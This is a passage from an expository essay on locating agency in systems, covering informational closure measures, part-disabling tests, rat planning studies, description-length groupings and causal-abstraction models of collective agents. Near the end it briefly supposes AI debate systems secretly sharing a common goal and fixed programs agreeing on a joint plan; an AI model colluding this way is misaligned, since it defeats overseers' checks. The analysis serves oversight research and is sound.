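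*Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) begins more neutrally, with two interacting parts and no assumption that either is an agent. It uses randomised interventions to measure influence in both directions, and bases agency on features such as how asymmetric, persistent and selective that influence is. But the observer still has to choose the initial division into parts, so on the drive to the airport, an analyst would have to take the measurements once with the device grouped with the driver and again with it in the other part.

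## Finding which parts plan and model the future

A candidate part can pass every test so far and still consist mostly of components that do no planning. For example, a car with its driver and navigation device behaves as if it wanted to reach the airport, but its tyres don't plan the route. The *concentration of planning* is the degree to which a system's planning depends on a few of its parts. One way to measure it is to disable the parts one at a time and record what the system can no longer do.

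### Disabling one part at a time

Performance on a single task is a poor guide, because a car without tyres doesn't reach the airport either. A planner matters most when a routine stops working. Consider an invented example, a warehouse robot that has fetched boxes from the same shelf many times. One part plans its routes and another drives its motors. Somebody then blocks the usual aisle, so the robot has to find another way. These are its success rates:

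| Condition | Familiar route | After the aisle is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Planner disabled | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Motor part disabled | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Disabling the planner lowers the robot's performance by 0.05 on the familiar route and by 0.55 after the change, a difference of 0.50. Disabling the motor part lowers it by 0.80 before the change and 0.70 after. The robot needs both parts, but only the planner matters more after the change. Planning would be highly concentrated if one part accounted for the whole 0.50, and spread out if ten parts accounted for 0.05 each.

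A loss of this kind doesn't prove that a part plans. The robot would also do badly after the change if it lost the camera that shows the aisle is blocked. To distinguish the two cases, an experimenter could tell the robot directly that the aisle is blocked. The robot should then recover if it is missing only its camera, but not if it is missing its planner. The memory that stores the warehouse map is harder to separate from the planner, because the planner can't plan a route without the map.

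Redundant parts cause the opposite error. If the robot had two planners and either could do the job, disabling one would change very little, and the analyst might conclude that neither plans. Disabling parts in pairs would reveal them, but a system with 20 parts has 190 pairs. If there might be a third planner, the analyst would also have to test 1,140 groups of three.

### Information about the surroundings

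An analyst who cannot disable parts of a system can instead look for parts that carry information about their surroundings. In 2006, Nils Bertschinger and colleagues introduced a measure of this that starts from *informational closure*. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) loosely explains closure as the property of a system that one can describe without referring to its environment. If S is a part's present state, S′ its next state and E the present state of its surroundings, the part is closed when I(S′; E | S) = 0, which means that someone who knows S learns nothing more about S′ from E.

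A stone in a sealed box is closed for the dull reason that its surroundings don't affect it. Bertschinger and colleagues were interested in systems that need little information from outside because they already model it. Their measure, *non-trivial informational closure*, is

NTIC = I(S′; E) − I(S′; E | S).

The first term is large if the surroundings help predict the part's next state. The second is small if the part's present state already provides the same predictive information.

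Suppose a traffic light is red or green for a minute at a time and either alternates or changes at random, as if by a coin toss every minute. The table gives the scores, in bits, of several simple parts.

| Part | Traffic light | I(S′; E) | I(S′; E given S) | NTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Camera that shows the light one minute late | random | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The same camera | alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 |
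| Clock that keeps step with the light | alternating | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch that flips after every red minute | random | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The clock deserves its score because it would stay in step with the light even inside a closed drawer. The camera gets the same score only because the light is so regular. It would lose track if someone covered the lens, but the record alone doesn't show this difference. The switch has a negative score because neither its own state nor the light alone predicts its next state, although the two together determine it. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014) calls such cases complementary.

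*The Information Theory of Individuality* also shows that NTIC is the difference between two measures of autonomy. The first, I(S′; S), counts everything that the system's present state predicts about its next state, while the second, I(S′; S | E), leaves out whatever the surroundings could also have predicted. Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues argue that the second measure works well for a system that can't influence its environment at all, but that the first is better for a system in full control of its environment, because the second would deny it credit for effects it had produced itself. They note that this difficulty calls into question the division between system and environment, which they had taken for granted. An analyst therefore can't use NTIC to draw a boundary without first deciding which effects to attribute to the system and which to its environment.

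Biehl and Kanai (2020), in *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter*, tested NTIC on a system that certainly models its surroundings. The system observes independent random events, such as coin tosses, and updates its beliefs about their probabilities by Bayes' rule, which only requires counting how often each result has come up. Its NTIC is the entropy of the counts minus the entropy of a single observation. For a fair coin, that is 0 bits after one toss, 0.5 after two, 0.81 after three and about 3.4 after a hundred, and it keeps rising without limit.

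NTIC rates this system highly, as a measure of modelling should. Still, the counter never becomes closed, because nobody could predict from the current counts how the next toss will change them. Even someone who already knows that the coin is fair can't use the counts to predict the next toss better, so the growing score reflects information about the past. Biehl and Kanai also tried to use a one-step version of NTIC to measure how much the system learns from each observation. This failed because the same tosses always give the same score, even though a system with firm prior beliefs learns less from them than one with weak beliefs.

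Zarncke's measures of memory and of one agent's model of another apply to the agents that his clustering algorithm finds. He counts an internal variable m as memory to the extent that its value k steps ago helps to predict the agent's next internal state:

I(m, k steps ago; next internal state | present sensory, active and other internal variables).

If a driver leaves the motorway because of a jam she passed ten minutes ago, and nothing else in her present state reveals the jam, her memory of it gets a positive score. Zarncke warns that a variable can also look like memory because it changes slowly. The formula leaves out the present value of m, so an engine's temperature a minute ago can stand in for its temperature now.

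Zarncke's measure of whether one agent models another uses the other agent's action in place of the next internal state. Suppose two drivers often meet at a narrow bridge. The second driver gives way half the time, depending on her mood that week, and the first driver can use his memory of their last meeting to predict whether she will give way, with 90% accuracy. If nothing he can see helps predict her choice, his memory scores 0.53 bits. But as in the search for boundaries, a hidden common cause could produce the same score even if neither driver had any idea what the other was like. Zarncke has not yet built either measure into his algorithm.

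### Prediction without planning

All these measures detect information, and some writers think the right kind of information is enough for agency. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its surroundings to prepare for further interaction. At the lowest level, sorting incoming data into categories is enough, and they accept that a system of four electrons could qualify. At a higher level, an agent models situations that have not occurred and uses these models to prepare its next action. Planning belongs at this level because it requires predictions about actions the agent may never take.

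A navigation device that shows only the arrival time on the current road predicts the result of one course of action, but it doesn't plan. To plan, it needs a forecast for each of several routes and a way to rank them. Suppose a device predicts 40 minutes by the motorway and 35 by the back roads, and recommends the back roads. An engineer can test whether the forecasts determine the recommendation by changing the motorway figure inside the device to 30 while the traffic stays the same. If the device now recommends the motorway, it was comparing consequences. In a device that doesn't compare routes, changing the arrival time alters only the display.

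Biehl and Kanai's counter has the same limitation. After counting enough tosses of a biased coin, it could predict later tosses well, but it has no actions to choose between. A part that plans without predicting is less common, because planning requires predictions, though a separate part may supply them.

### Silencing parts of animal brains

Neuroscientists have used the disabling test on animals. In *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) adapted a task from human research so that rats would make many planned choices in one session. They then used the drug muscimol to temporarily suppress neurons in parts of the rats' brains.

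*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (2022), a later study of rats trained on the task, describes how it works. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One port makes the left outcome port available 80% of the time and the right outcome port 20% of the time, and the other does the reverse. The rat then goes to whichever outcome port is available. At any time, one outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%. These figures swap at unpredictable moments, but the links between choice ports and outcome ports never change for a given rat.

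If the right-hand outcome port is the good one, the choice port that usually leads there yields water with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the other with probability 0.32. A rat can learn which choice is better in two ways. In *model-free* learning, it repeats choices that led to water. In *model-based* learning, it learns which outcome port is good and works out which choice is likely to lead there.

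The two strategies differ after an uncommon transition. Suppose the rat makes the choice that usually leads left, but the right port opens and gives water. A model-free rat tends to repeat its choice, while a model-based rat tends to switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to the right port. If the model-based rat had thought both ports equally likely to be the better source of water, getting water would raise the probability for the right port to 0.8. Switching would then lead to water with probability 0.61 and repeating the choice with probability 0.39, ignoring the small chance that the ports have just swapped.

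Silencing the dorsal hippocampus, the upper part of a region important for memory and navigation, reduced the rats' use of the model-based strategy. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, a review, reports that silencing the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region above the eyes, had the same effect. According to the review, silencing provides evidence of causes, whereas a brain scan could have shown only an association. Since silencing either region weakened planning, neither can be the whole planner.

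What each region contributes is less clear. The later study concludes that the orbitofrontal cortex supports learning and not choice, meaning that it helps a rat find out which outcome port is good but isn't where the rat compares its options. In the warehouse example, this would make the region more like the camera or the map than the planner. The reviewers asked Miller and his co-authors to soften the claim that the region isn't needed for choice, because it might be needed in other settings.

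The rats' extensive practice is another difficulty. Miller and colleagues suggested that it might explain why the rats showed so little of the model-free learning that people show on such tasks. A well-trained rat might also learn a rule such as "after water on the right, choose the port that usually leads right", and follow it without comparing anything. *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments* (2026) describes the general problem that several strategies can produce behaviour that looks like planning, which makes it hard to connect brain activity to the planning itself.

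Evidence from navigation experiments is mixed. When a rat reaches a fork in a maze, it often pauses and looks one way and then the other, which researchers interpret as deliberation. Meyer-Mueller, Jacob and colleagues found in *Dorsal, but not ventral, hippocampal inactivation alters deliberation in rats* that silencing the dorsal hippocampus changed this behaviour, but silencing a lower part did not. But they also describe deliberation as a process carried out by a wide network.

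*Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023), however, reports that silencing the dorsal and intermediate hippocampus with a drug had only minimal effects on how well rats took new paths to a familiar goal. Before a rat sets off on such a path, cells in its hippocampus can fire in a sequence that matches the path it is about to take. This looks like a plan, and some researchers had suggested that the sequences help to guide the rat. The experimenters had checked that the dose suppressed the cells, so a weak drug doesn't explain the result.

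The two findings on the hippocampus may be compatible. In the navigation task, the goal stayed in one place throughout a session, while in the task with the ports, the better outcome kept moving. Perhaps a rat needs its hippocampus to connect an action with a changing outcome but can reach a fixed goal without it. No experiment described here tests that directly. Either way, activity that predicts an animal's path does not prove that the animal depends on it for planning.

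Human evidence points to another region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the lower middle of the front of the brain. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) compared 30 people with damage to this region with 19 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people. Those with ventromedial damage planned less well in the board game Four-in-a-Row, tending to overlook relevant information and look fewer moves ahead. The groups showed no difference on a version of the two-step task, but none of them, including the healthy people, showed signs of using a model, so the task couldn't show whether simple planning had survived the damage.

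Overall, the evidence favours the view that planning is distributed unevenly across the brain. Damage to the front of the brain or to the dorsal hippocampus impairs planning more than damage to many other places, but no experiment has isolated a region that does all the planning by itself. Several regions can still form a single planner. Cutting the connections between them, as surgeons did in split-brain patients, tests this more directly than silencing one region, which shows that the rest of the brain depends on it.

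### Advisers and clients

In a brain, the parts that plan at least share a body with the parts that want things and the parts that act. *Decomposing Agency* considers cases in which they don't. It describes several ways in which two parties can divide an agent's four features between them:

| Case | Goals | Awareness | Planning | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client who explains a problem to an adviser | client | client | adviser | client |
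| Patient who follows a doctor's prescription at home | patient | doctor | doctor | patient |
| Employer who commissions a website | employer | both | both | employee |
| Patient in a coma | patient | doctor | doctor | doctor |

If planning alone decided the boundary, the adviser would be the agent in the first row, even though the adviser takes no action and may forget the matter once the client has left. In the second row, the doctor would be the agent, even though the patient takes the pills. The rule gives a more natural answer in the last row, where the doctor also decides and acts, but it still leaves out the person whose wishes the treatment is meant to serve.

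An adviser's plan depends on the client's goal, and another equally good adviser would give the client much the same plan. Finding the part that plans therefore identifies what does the reasoning, which may be easy to replace, but not the source of the goal. *Decomposing Agency* argues that a system could provide useful plans without meaningfully having any goals of its own. People can already reason about how to achieve goals they don't hold, as when a householder works out how a burglar would get in and then buys a better lock.

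Advisers can also have ulterior motives, which the essay discusses at length. Suppose a financial adviser earns 1% commission on one fund and 3% on another. An experimenter could swap the two commissions and see whether the adviser's recommendations changed. If they did, the adviser would be planning for their own goal as well as the client's, which would be a good reason to treat them as a separate agent. If they didn't, there would be no sign of a separate goal, at least about commissions. A friend who never suggests anything illegal has a fixed bias, which narrows the range of plans but doesn't steer the person they advise toward any particular outcome.

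A reader of the essay objected that the four features are harder to separate than it suggests. A good planner also makes plans to find things out, so planning and awareness affect each other, and parts that developed together should work better than parts combined at random. For example, if the client leaves out a fact that matters, an adviser who can't ask questions will produce a poor plan, however good the reasoning. The analyst should therefore treat an adviser who asks questions as supplying some of the awareness too.

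### What general agents must know

Could there be an agent with no model of its surroundings anywhere? For sufficiently general agents, a theorem that Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved in 2025 says no. It concerns an agent that receives a goal as an input, and an environment with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. The environment's rules stay the same, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most n steps, the agent succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action leads from one given state to another, and the error is at most

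√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof extracts the estimate from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a road has a 30% chance of being jammed each morning, independent of other mornings, and an agent has to drive along it on 100 mornings. The agent can aim for "at most k jams" or "more than k jams", and its first action commits it to one. A perfect agent aims for "more than k" when k is 29 or less, and for "at most k" when k is 30 or more. An experimenter who finds the value of k at which the choice changes learns that the agent puts the chance of a jam at about 30%.

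An agent with δ = 0.1 may change at a slightly wrong value. With P = 0.3, the formula limits the error to 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and to 0.22 for goals of 11 steps. It gives no limit for goals of a single step, so an agent that pursues only immediate goals can do well without a predictive model.

The theorem is of limited use for drawing boundaries because it applies to whichever system has the policy. A driver who can reach any address with a navigation device, but gets lost without it, satisfies the condition only together with the device. The theorem then implies that the pair contains a model of the roads, but it doesn't show where in the pair that model is. It may be almost entirely in the device.

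The theorem also doesn't show that the model is a separate component. The experimenter infers the probabilities from the agent's choices, without looking inside the agent. The same method would work on a lookup table covering every state and goal, because the table's entries determine the probabilities even though no part of it stores them. So the theorem guarantees that the agent contains information about the environment, but not that it has a part that plans.

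### When modelling and planning are entangled

A system that plans may not have separate parts for modelling and planning. One argument from discussions of agent design is that for any agent with separate parts, somebody could build another that reaches the same plan, given enough time, without the separation. The second agent might adjust a plan directly according to how well it works across many possible models of the world, instead of first choosing a model and then a plan. Its search would still favour models that fit its observations, so it would still be modelling the world, but perhaps without a separate world model that an analyst could find and remove.

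A simpler case is a navigation device that stores the best exit for every junction and destination, and corrects the entries whenever a trip takes longer than expected. With 1,000 junctions, each also a possible destination, it has about a million entries, and each reflects both where the roads go and which way is best. Erasing a thousand of them would spoil some trips and leave the others unaffected, and the loss would be about the same before and after a road closure. Disabling small groups of entries would therefore reveal no planner, while disabling the whole device would show that the driver depends on it to adapt, so the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the system.

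Some language-model systems are instead deliberately divided in two. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a learned core that predicts text, including plans and requests to use tools, and an external program that carries out the requests. The program also controls what stays in memory, which tools the core can use, and when to retry or stop. The paper argues that in a brain, by contrast, the parts that predict are not functionally separate from those that control muscles, store memories and process feedback.

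Even with this division, the planner isn't easy to locate. The core writes the plan, but if the external program stores it and supplies it again at each step, disabling that storage could ruin a long task just as disabling the core would. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* notes that the same model can be reliable or unstable depending on details such as the format of its instructions. The division can also weaken over time. When developers train a core on the results of long tasks with tools, it can learn for itself when to stop, what to record and how to recover from errors, even if its connection to the external program doesn't change. An analyst who has found which parts do the planning in one version of such a system would therefore have to repeat the disabling tests on the next version.

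## Deciding whether several parts form one agent

When several parts of a system pursue goals, they may be separate agents or members of one larger agent. Two couriers on the same streets might have separate deliveries or be carrying out a single plan. An analyst can decide by comparing code lengths again, this time for different ways of dividing the parts among agents.

### The shortest description of a grouping

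A *grouping* assigns each part to an agent. Its total description length is

L(grouping) + Σ L(goal of each agent) + L(behaviour | grouping, goals),

and the analyst chooses the grouping with the smallest total. This extends minimum description length, the standard rule in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*. *An information-theoretic framework for resolving community structure in complex networks* applied the same idea to scientific journals that cite one another. It compared divisions into one to five groups, and four groups gave the shortest description. Journals in a group needn't want anything, so a grouping of agents needs the extra term for goals.

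Suppose two couriers make 100 moves between them, with four options for each move. Each courier may be heading for one of 64 addresses, which takes 6 bits to name. Or the pair may have a joint goal, such as delivering a certain set of parcels as early as possible, which takes 20 bits. If a goal predicts a fraction q of the moves, and the three wrong moves are always equally likely, each move takes

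−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/3)

bits on average. For now, we assume that q is known in advance.

| Description | Moves predicted | Bits for goals | Bits for moves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No goal | – | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Two separate goals | 70% | 12 | 135.7 | 147.7 |
| One joint goal | 90% | 20 | 62.7 | 82.7 |
| One joint goal that predicts less | 72% | 20 | 129.9 | 149.9 |

If one courier often waits at a corner to take parcels from the other, which neither courier's own address would explain, a joint goal might predict 90% of the moves. The couriers then count as one agent. If the joint goal predicts only 72% of the moves, they count as two, even though it still predicts more than the separate goals do, because it takes 8 more bits to state and has to predict about 73% to make up for them.

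The totals leave out the bits needed to name the grouping, because they are the same for every grouping and so don't affect the choice. Ten couriers would have 115,975 possible groupings, and naming any one of them would take 16.8 bits if all the codes were the same length. These bits would matter if the analyst gave shorter codes to some groupings, such as those with few agents.

The margin at 72% is only 2.2 bits, or odds of less than 5 to 1, and it depends on the length of the record because stating the goals takes the same number of bits however many moves there are. With the same accuracies, the joint goal would have the smaller total after about 140 moves.

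The margin also depends on knowing the accuracies. If the analyst has to state the number of wrong moves, once for a single agent or once per courier for two agents, the totals become 153.1 bits for the joint goal and 153.0 bits for the separate goals. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on small gaps. It notes that codes that state a model and then the data are generally not the most efficient, and that the result depends on how precisely one states the model.

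It is harder to decide whether parts with the same goal form one agent. On the drive past 20 junctions, the navigation device always displayed the best exit, and the driver took a different exit at two of them. If the record includes the display, treating the two as one agent takes 29.5 bits: 10 for the address, 4.4 to report that the display made no errors, and 15.1 to correct the driver's exits. Treating them as two agents takes 39.5 bits if the address is named twice, but a sensible code would let the analyst state the second goal as "the same as the first", which might take 1 bit and bring the total to 30.5. A longer record wouldn't widen this 1-bit gap, because both descriptions make the same predictions. The analyst would need cases where a joint plan leads to behavior that two separate planners with the same goal wouldn't produce.

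### Why separate agents from the world at all

Dobrev (2012), in *The Definition of AI in Terms of Multi Agent Systems*, remarked early on that a model of the world often becomes simpler when it separates agents from the rest of the world. He considers a program that plays tic-tac-toe without being told that it has an opponent. After each of its crosses, a nought appears on the board. If the program models the noughts as part of the world, its model has to contain the opponent's whole method of play. The model can be much simpler if the program assumes that somebody places the noughts and wants the program to lose.

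Dobrev also proves that every world with several agents has an equivalent world with only one, in which the rules the other agents follow are part of the world. The evidence therefore can't distinguish the two models, and he prefers the one with several agents because it is simpler and easier to find. He sees little point in treating a vacuum cleaner as an agent, since its behaviour has no hidden complexity to separate out.

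Dobrev doesn't count bits, but the grouping rule makes his comparison exact. The rule also applies to his example of a sunbather who brings gifts to a "god of suntan" to keep the clouds away. Dobrev holds that it matters only whether the gifts lead to more sunny days, not whether the god exists. By the grouping rule, the god belongs in the model only if including him shortens the record of the weather by more bits than it takes to describe him.

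### Recognising a team from its moves

*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) tests a similar method on small groups. It models a team as one imaginary agent that controls all the members and tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each member carries out its part of the joint plan. A player outside the team treats the team's moves as a predictable part of the environment and plans the best response.

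The method assigns each possible team structure a probability proportional to

P(structure) × P(first move | structure) × P(second move | structure) × …,

where better moves are more probable and a separate number sets how competent the hunters are. Taking −log₂ of this product turns it into a description length. The first term becomes the bits for the grouping, and the others become the bits for the behaviour. There is no term for the goals because the rewards are known.

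In the experiments, three hunters moved around a grid with two stags and two hares. A hunter who caught a hare got 1 point. A stag was worth 20 points, split between the hunters who caught it, but at least two hunters had to enter its square at the same moment. The hares stayed still and the stags moved away from nearby hunters, so hunters had to corner a stag to catch it. The game ended with the first catch. Shum and colleagues showed 37 people nine scenes from this game, a few moves at a time, and asked them how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating.

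The method gave answers close to people's, whether all three hunters were working together, only two were, or none were. A single move was often enough to reveal a team. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside at the last moment to catch a hare, and both the people's judgements and the method's changed. In another, people identified a team sooner than the method did. Shum and colleagues had given every structure the same starting probability, and raising it for cooperative ones brought the method closer to people's judgements. In coding terms, people may use fewer bits to state that a group is a team.

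Agreement with people's judgements shows that the method infers groups somewhat as people do, but it is weaker evidence that those groups are right. Cooperating in these scenes always meant moving towards the same square, so a much simpler rule that groups converging hunters might also have done well. Shum and colleagues proposed harder tests with doors, buttons and hunters who could block one another. They also note that the method scales poorly with the number of agents.

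*Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (2023) models a person and a robot assistant as a single mind with one goal and one joint plan, and assumes that the person chooses instructions to communicate the plan. An observer can then infer the pair's goal from both their words and their actions. Because the model assumes that the two are a team, the observer can't use it to test whether they share a goal.

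### Kosoy's collective intent

Jan Kulveit has called for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. In *Hierarchical Agency: A Missing Piece in AI Alignment*, he suggests treating a collective as an agent if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it, but says he has no satisfactory answer yet. Kosoy replied with a toy model that applies the same definition to both individuals and groups.

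In Kosoy's model, an agent's decision and the state of the world together determine the probability of each outcome. The agent may have any utility function, and any belief about how the state of the world depends on its decision. Kosoy attributes *intent* to a decision if at least one combination of belief and utility function makes it the single best choice. A group's decision consists of the decisions of all its members, and everyone outside the group counts as part of the world. The group has *collective intent* if its joint decision meets the same condition.

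She gives the example of two players who can each choose heads, choose tails or flip a fair coin. Nothing else in their world varies. If both flip, the four outcomes (two heads, two tails and the two mixed results) each have a probability of 1/4. The pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities, which can't be higher than all of them. Whatever the pair wanted, some definite choice would serve it at least as well as flipping, so the pair has no collective intent.

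But each player can have intent individually. The first may want the results to match and believe that the second will choose tails if he chooses heads, heads if he chooses tails, and a coin flip if he flips. He then expects a match half the time if he flips and never otherwise, so flipping is better than either alternative. The second may want the results to differ and believe that the first will make the same choice he does, whether heads, tails or a flip. Each player has a reason to flip because he believes the other's choice depends on his own. Nobody outside the pair could respond to the pair's choice in this way. If a third player were trying to guess the results, the pair might flip coins to be unpredictable, and flipping could then have collective intent too.

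Every pair of definite choices passes Kosoy's test. If both players choose heads, we can assign a utility of 1 to two heads and 0 to everything else. The expected utility is then 1 if both choose heads, 1/2 if one of them flips instead, and 1/4 if both flip. The same reasoning covers the other three definite pairs, even if the players are strangers in different rooms. The test can therefore show that a joint decision lacks collective intent, but passing it is no evidence that two people act as a single agent.

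Subtracting the length of the goal might fix this, and Kosoy mentions some form of ADAM, her measure that does so, as a possible part of a fuller theory. Suppose the players make definite, patternless choices in 100 rounds. A goal that names a new desired outcome for every round takes 2 bits a round, or 200 bits, which is as long as a list of the choices. Subtracting that length removes any gain from making the goal fit the record.

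The repair is only partial, however. Suppose the players' choices match in every round. The joint goal "we want to match" might take 4 bits, and stating which side they chose in each round takes another 100. We can use this goal only if we drop the requirement of a single best choice, because two tails are as good as two heads. The mechanism "the second player copies the first" might also take 4 bits, plus 100 for the choices, so the record doesn't show whether the players share a goal. An experimenter could find out by announcing that the second player must choose tails in the next round. A first player who wants to match would also choose tails, while one who is only being copied would have no reason to.

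*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a different criterion, based on the members' welfare. It combines the members' beliefs into a shared belief and accepts the group only if every member expects to be at least as well off under the shared belief as under its own. Suppose two couriers both value an on-time delivery at 10 and a late one at 0. One puts the chance of being on time at 0.6, the other puts it at 0.8, and the shared belief puts it at 0.7. The first courier's expected welfare rises from 6 to 7, but the second's falls from 8 to 7, so the pair doesn't qualify. A pair could therefore follow a single plan and still fail this test because one member is more optimistic than the other.

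### Collective agents as causal abstractions

Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent if a simpler causal model that replaces the group with one agent gives the same results as the detailed model. They use mechanised causal graphs, in which an experimenter can change the rule that governs each variable.

They define agency by *rational response*. A mechanism responds rationally to a utility function if, however the other mechanisms are set, it follows a rule that a chosen standard of rationality allows. They mainly use *best response*, which allows a rule only if no other rule would give higher expected utility with everything else unchanged.

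Kenton and colleagues represent utilities as separate variables in the graph. Jørgensen and colleagues instead treat a utility as a function of ordinary variables, such as the number of bicycles in the world, because different agents' utilities can be logically connected. If one agent wants more bicycles and another wants fewer, no experimenter could change one utility without changing the other.

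Their requirement that a non-trivial agent behave differently in at least two settings excludes a rock but, read literally, still includes some things that aren't agents. For example, a rougher road wears down a tyre, which changes how the tyre grips in the rain. The tyre's rule then differs between two settings, and a goal that ranks all outcomes equally fits it. An analyst should also ask whether the goal predicts anything.

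The simpler model must be a *causal abstraction* of the detailed one. Each of its variables stands for its own set of detailed variables, and there are two translations, τ for the values of variables and ω for the changes that an experimenter makes to mechanisms. For every change y that has a translation, and for no change at all, the models must agree:

P(translated values in the detailed model, after y) = P(values in the simple model, after ω(y)).

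For example, a detailed model might contain a driver, a navigation device and an arrival, while a simple one might contain only a route and an arrival. If somebody closes a bridge and the detailed model gives a 90% chance of reaching the airport, the simple model must also give 90%. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the simple model has a counterpart in the detailed one.

### The actor and the critic

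Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to *actor-critic* systems, a common design in reinforcement learning. One part, the critic, predicts the reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, chooses an action. The critic does well if its predictions are accurate, and the actor does well if the critic predicts a high reward for the chosen action. Neither part has the actual reward as its goal, but the system as a whole seems to pursue it.

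Suppose an action leads to one of two states. State 1 brings a reward with probability 0.8, and state 0 with probability 0.2. Action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.3, and action B with probability 0.6. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 for A and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an experimenter swaps the reward probabilities of the two states, the predictions become 0.62 for A and 0.44 for B, and the actor chooses A.

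A single agent that maximised the reward would do the same arithmetic and make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for all values of the probabilities. They also prove that a model with only the action, the state and the reward is a strong abstraction of the full model. In this simpler model, the action is the decision of an agent whose utility is the reward.

The proof of abstraction solves a puzzle from earlier work. A rule designed for diagrams with one agent implies that neither the actor nor the critic has an incentive to influence the state, although the system clearly behaves as if it had one. Kenton and colleagues had suggested, without giving an argument, that a diagram with a single agent might describe the system better, and the proof provides an argument for this.

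The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are always right. It also covers only changes that the simple model can represent. Since that model has no variable for the critic, it can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic's predictions. In the detailed model, the actor would follow the false predictions and might lose the reward. An analyst who expects tampering therefore has a reason to keep the two parts separate.

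### When a shared goal is not enough

Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of two agents that have the same utility function but don't form a collective agent. Each agent chooses 0 or 1. Each gets a utility of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they choose differently.

The two choices could be depots where two couriers meet to exchange parcels. Meeting at the small depot saves an hour, and meeting at the large one saves two. Meeting at either depot is a *Nash equilibrium*, which means that no one can do better by changing only their own choice. A courier who switched alone would miss the other. A single agent in control of both couriers would always choose the large depot. The detailed model therefore has two solutions and the simple model has only one, so the simple model isn't an abstraction of the detailed one.

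The result changes if each courier assumes that the other will adapt to whatever he chooses. Both then go to the large depot, and the pair qualifies as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this reasoning *first mover rationality*. Whether the couriers form a collective agent therefore depends on both what they want and how they reason about each other.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that some groups can't form a non-trivial agent. Their proposition applies when the simple model is a strong abstraction and two further conditions hold:

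1. Each mechanism in the group is fixed, so no change to the other mechanisms affects it.
2. The translation of the group's inputs loses no detail, so different inputs in the detailed model remain different in the simple one.

The proof starts with any two settings of the other mechanisms in the simple model. Since the abstraction is strong, changes in the detailed model can produce both. The group's mechanisms are fixed, so the group responds to its inputs the same way in both cases. This remains true after translation to the simple model because the inputs keep all their detail. The agent in the simple model therefore behaves the same in every setting, which makes it trivial.

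A level-crossing barrier shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the barrier always closes at a red light and always stays open at amber, but the simple model merges red and amber into "not green". If 90% of the "not green" signals are red, the barrier closes at 90% of them. If someone reduces the share of red to half, it closes at 50%. In the simple model, the barrier's rule seems to have changed, although it hasn't.

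Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could help to check AI systems meant to argue against each other, since a secret common goal would defeat the purpose. The first condition limits how much reassurance the proposition can give. Two finished programs may follow fixed rules and still read each other's messages, compare consequences and agree on a plan. The proposition would apply to them because their rules don't change, even though their actions do.

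### Countries as voters

To see how well the framework works when the match is only approximate, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then reduced the citizens' values of a by various amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and recorded the new equilibrium. They asked whether a model with only five agents, one for each country, could predict it.

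They compared three voting rules. In *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* voting, citizens report their preferences, the country adopts the level with the highest total utility, and payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. In *median voting*, the country adopts the median of the citizens' preferred levels. Under a *random dictator*, a randomly chosen citizen decides.

For example, suppose a country has three citizens with utilities of 4q − q², 6q − q² and 14q − q², and we ignore the rest of the world. The citizens prefer q to be 2, 3 and 7 respectively. The first rule maximises the sum of their utilities, 24q − 3q², and gives a level of 4. Median voting gives 3, and a random dictator gives 2, 3 or 7. The sum has the same form as a citizen's utility, so under the first rule the country behaves exactly like one agent whose utility is this sum. In the full simulation, the country model is also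 an exact abstraction under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting.

In the simple model, each country has a utility of Aq − Bq² − DQ², and in equilibrium

q = α/2 − δQ, with α = A/B and δ = D/B.

Jørgensen and colleagues assumed that changes in the citizens' preferences affect only α. In most cases, they estimated δ by changing preferences in the other countries and observing how q varied with Q. This estimate would have been biased under a random dictator, so in that case they used the average of the citizens' own ratios d/b. They then trained a neural network to calculate the five values of α from the changes in all 1,000 citizens' preferences.

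The table gives the errors for 500 new sets of changes, added up over the countries. The baseline always predicts the equilibrium without changes, or its average for a random dictator.

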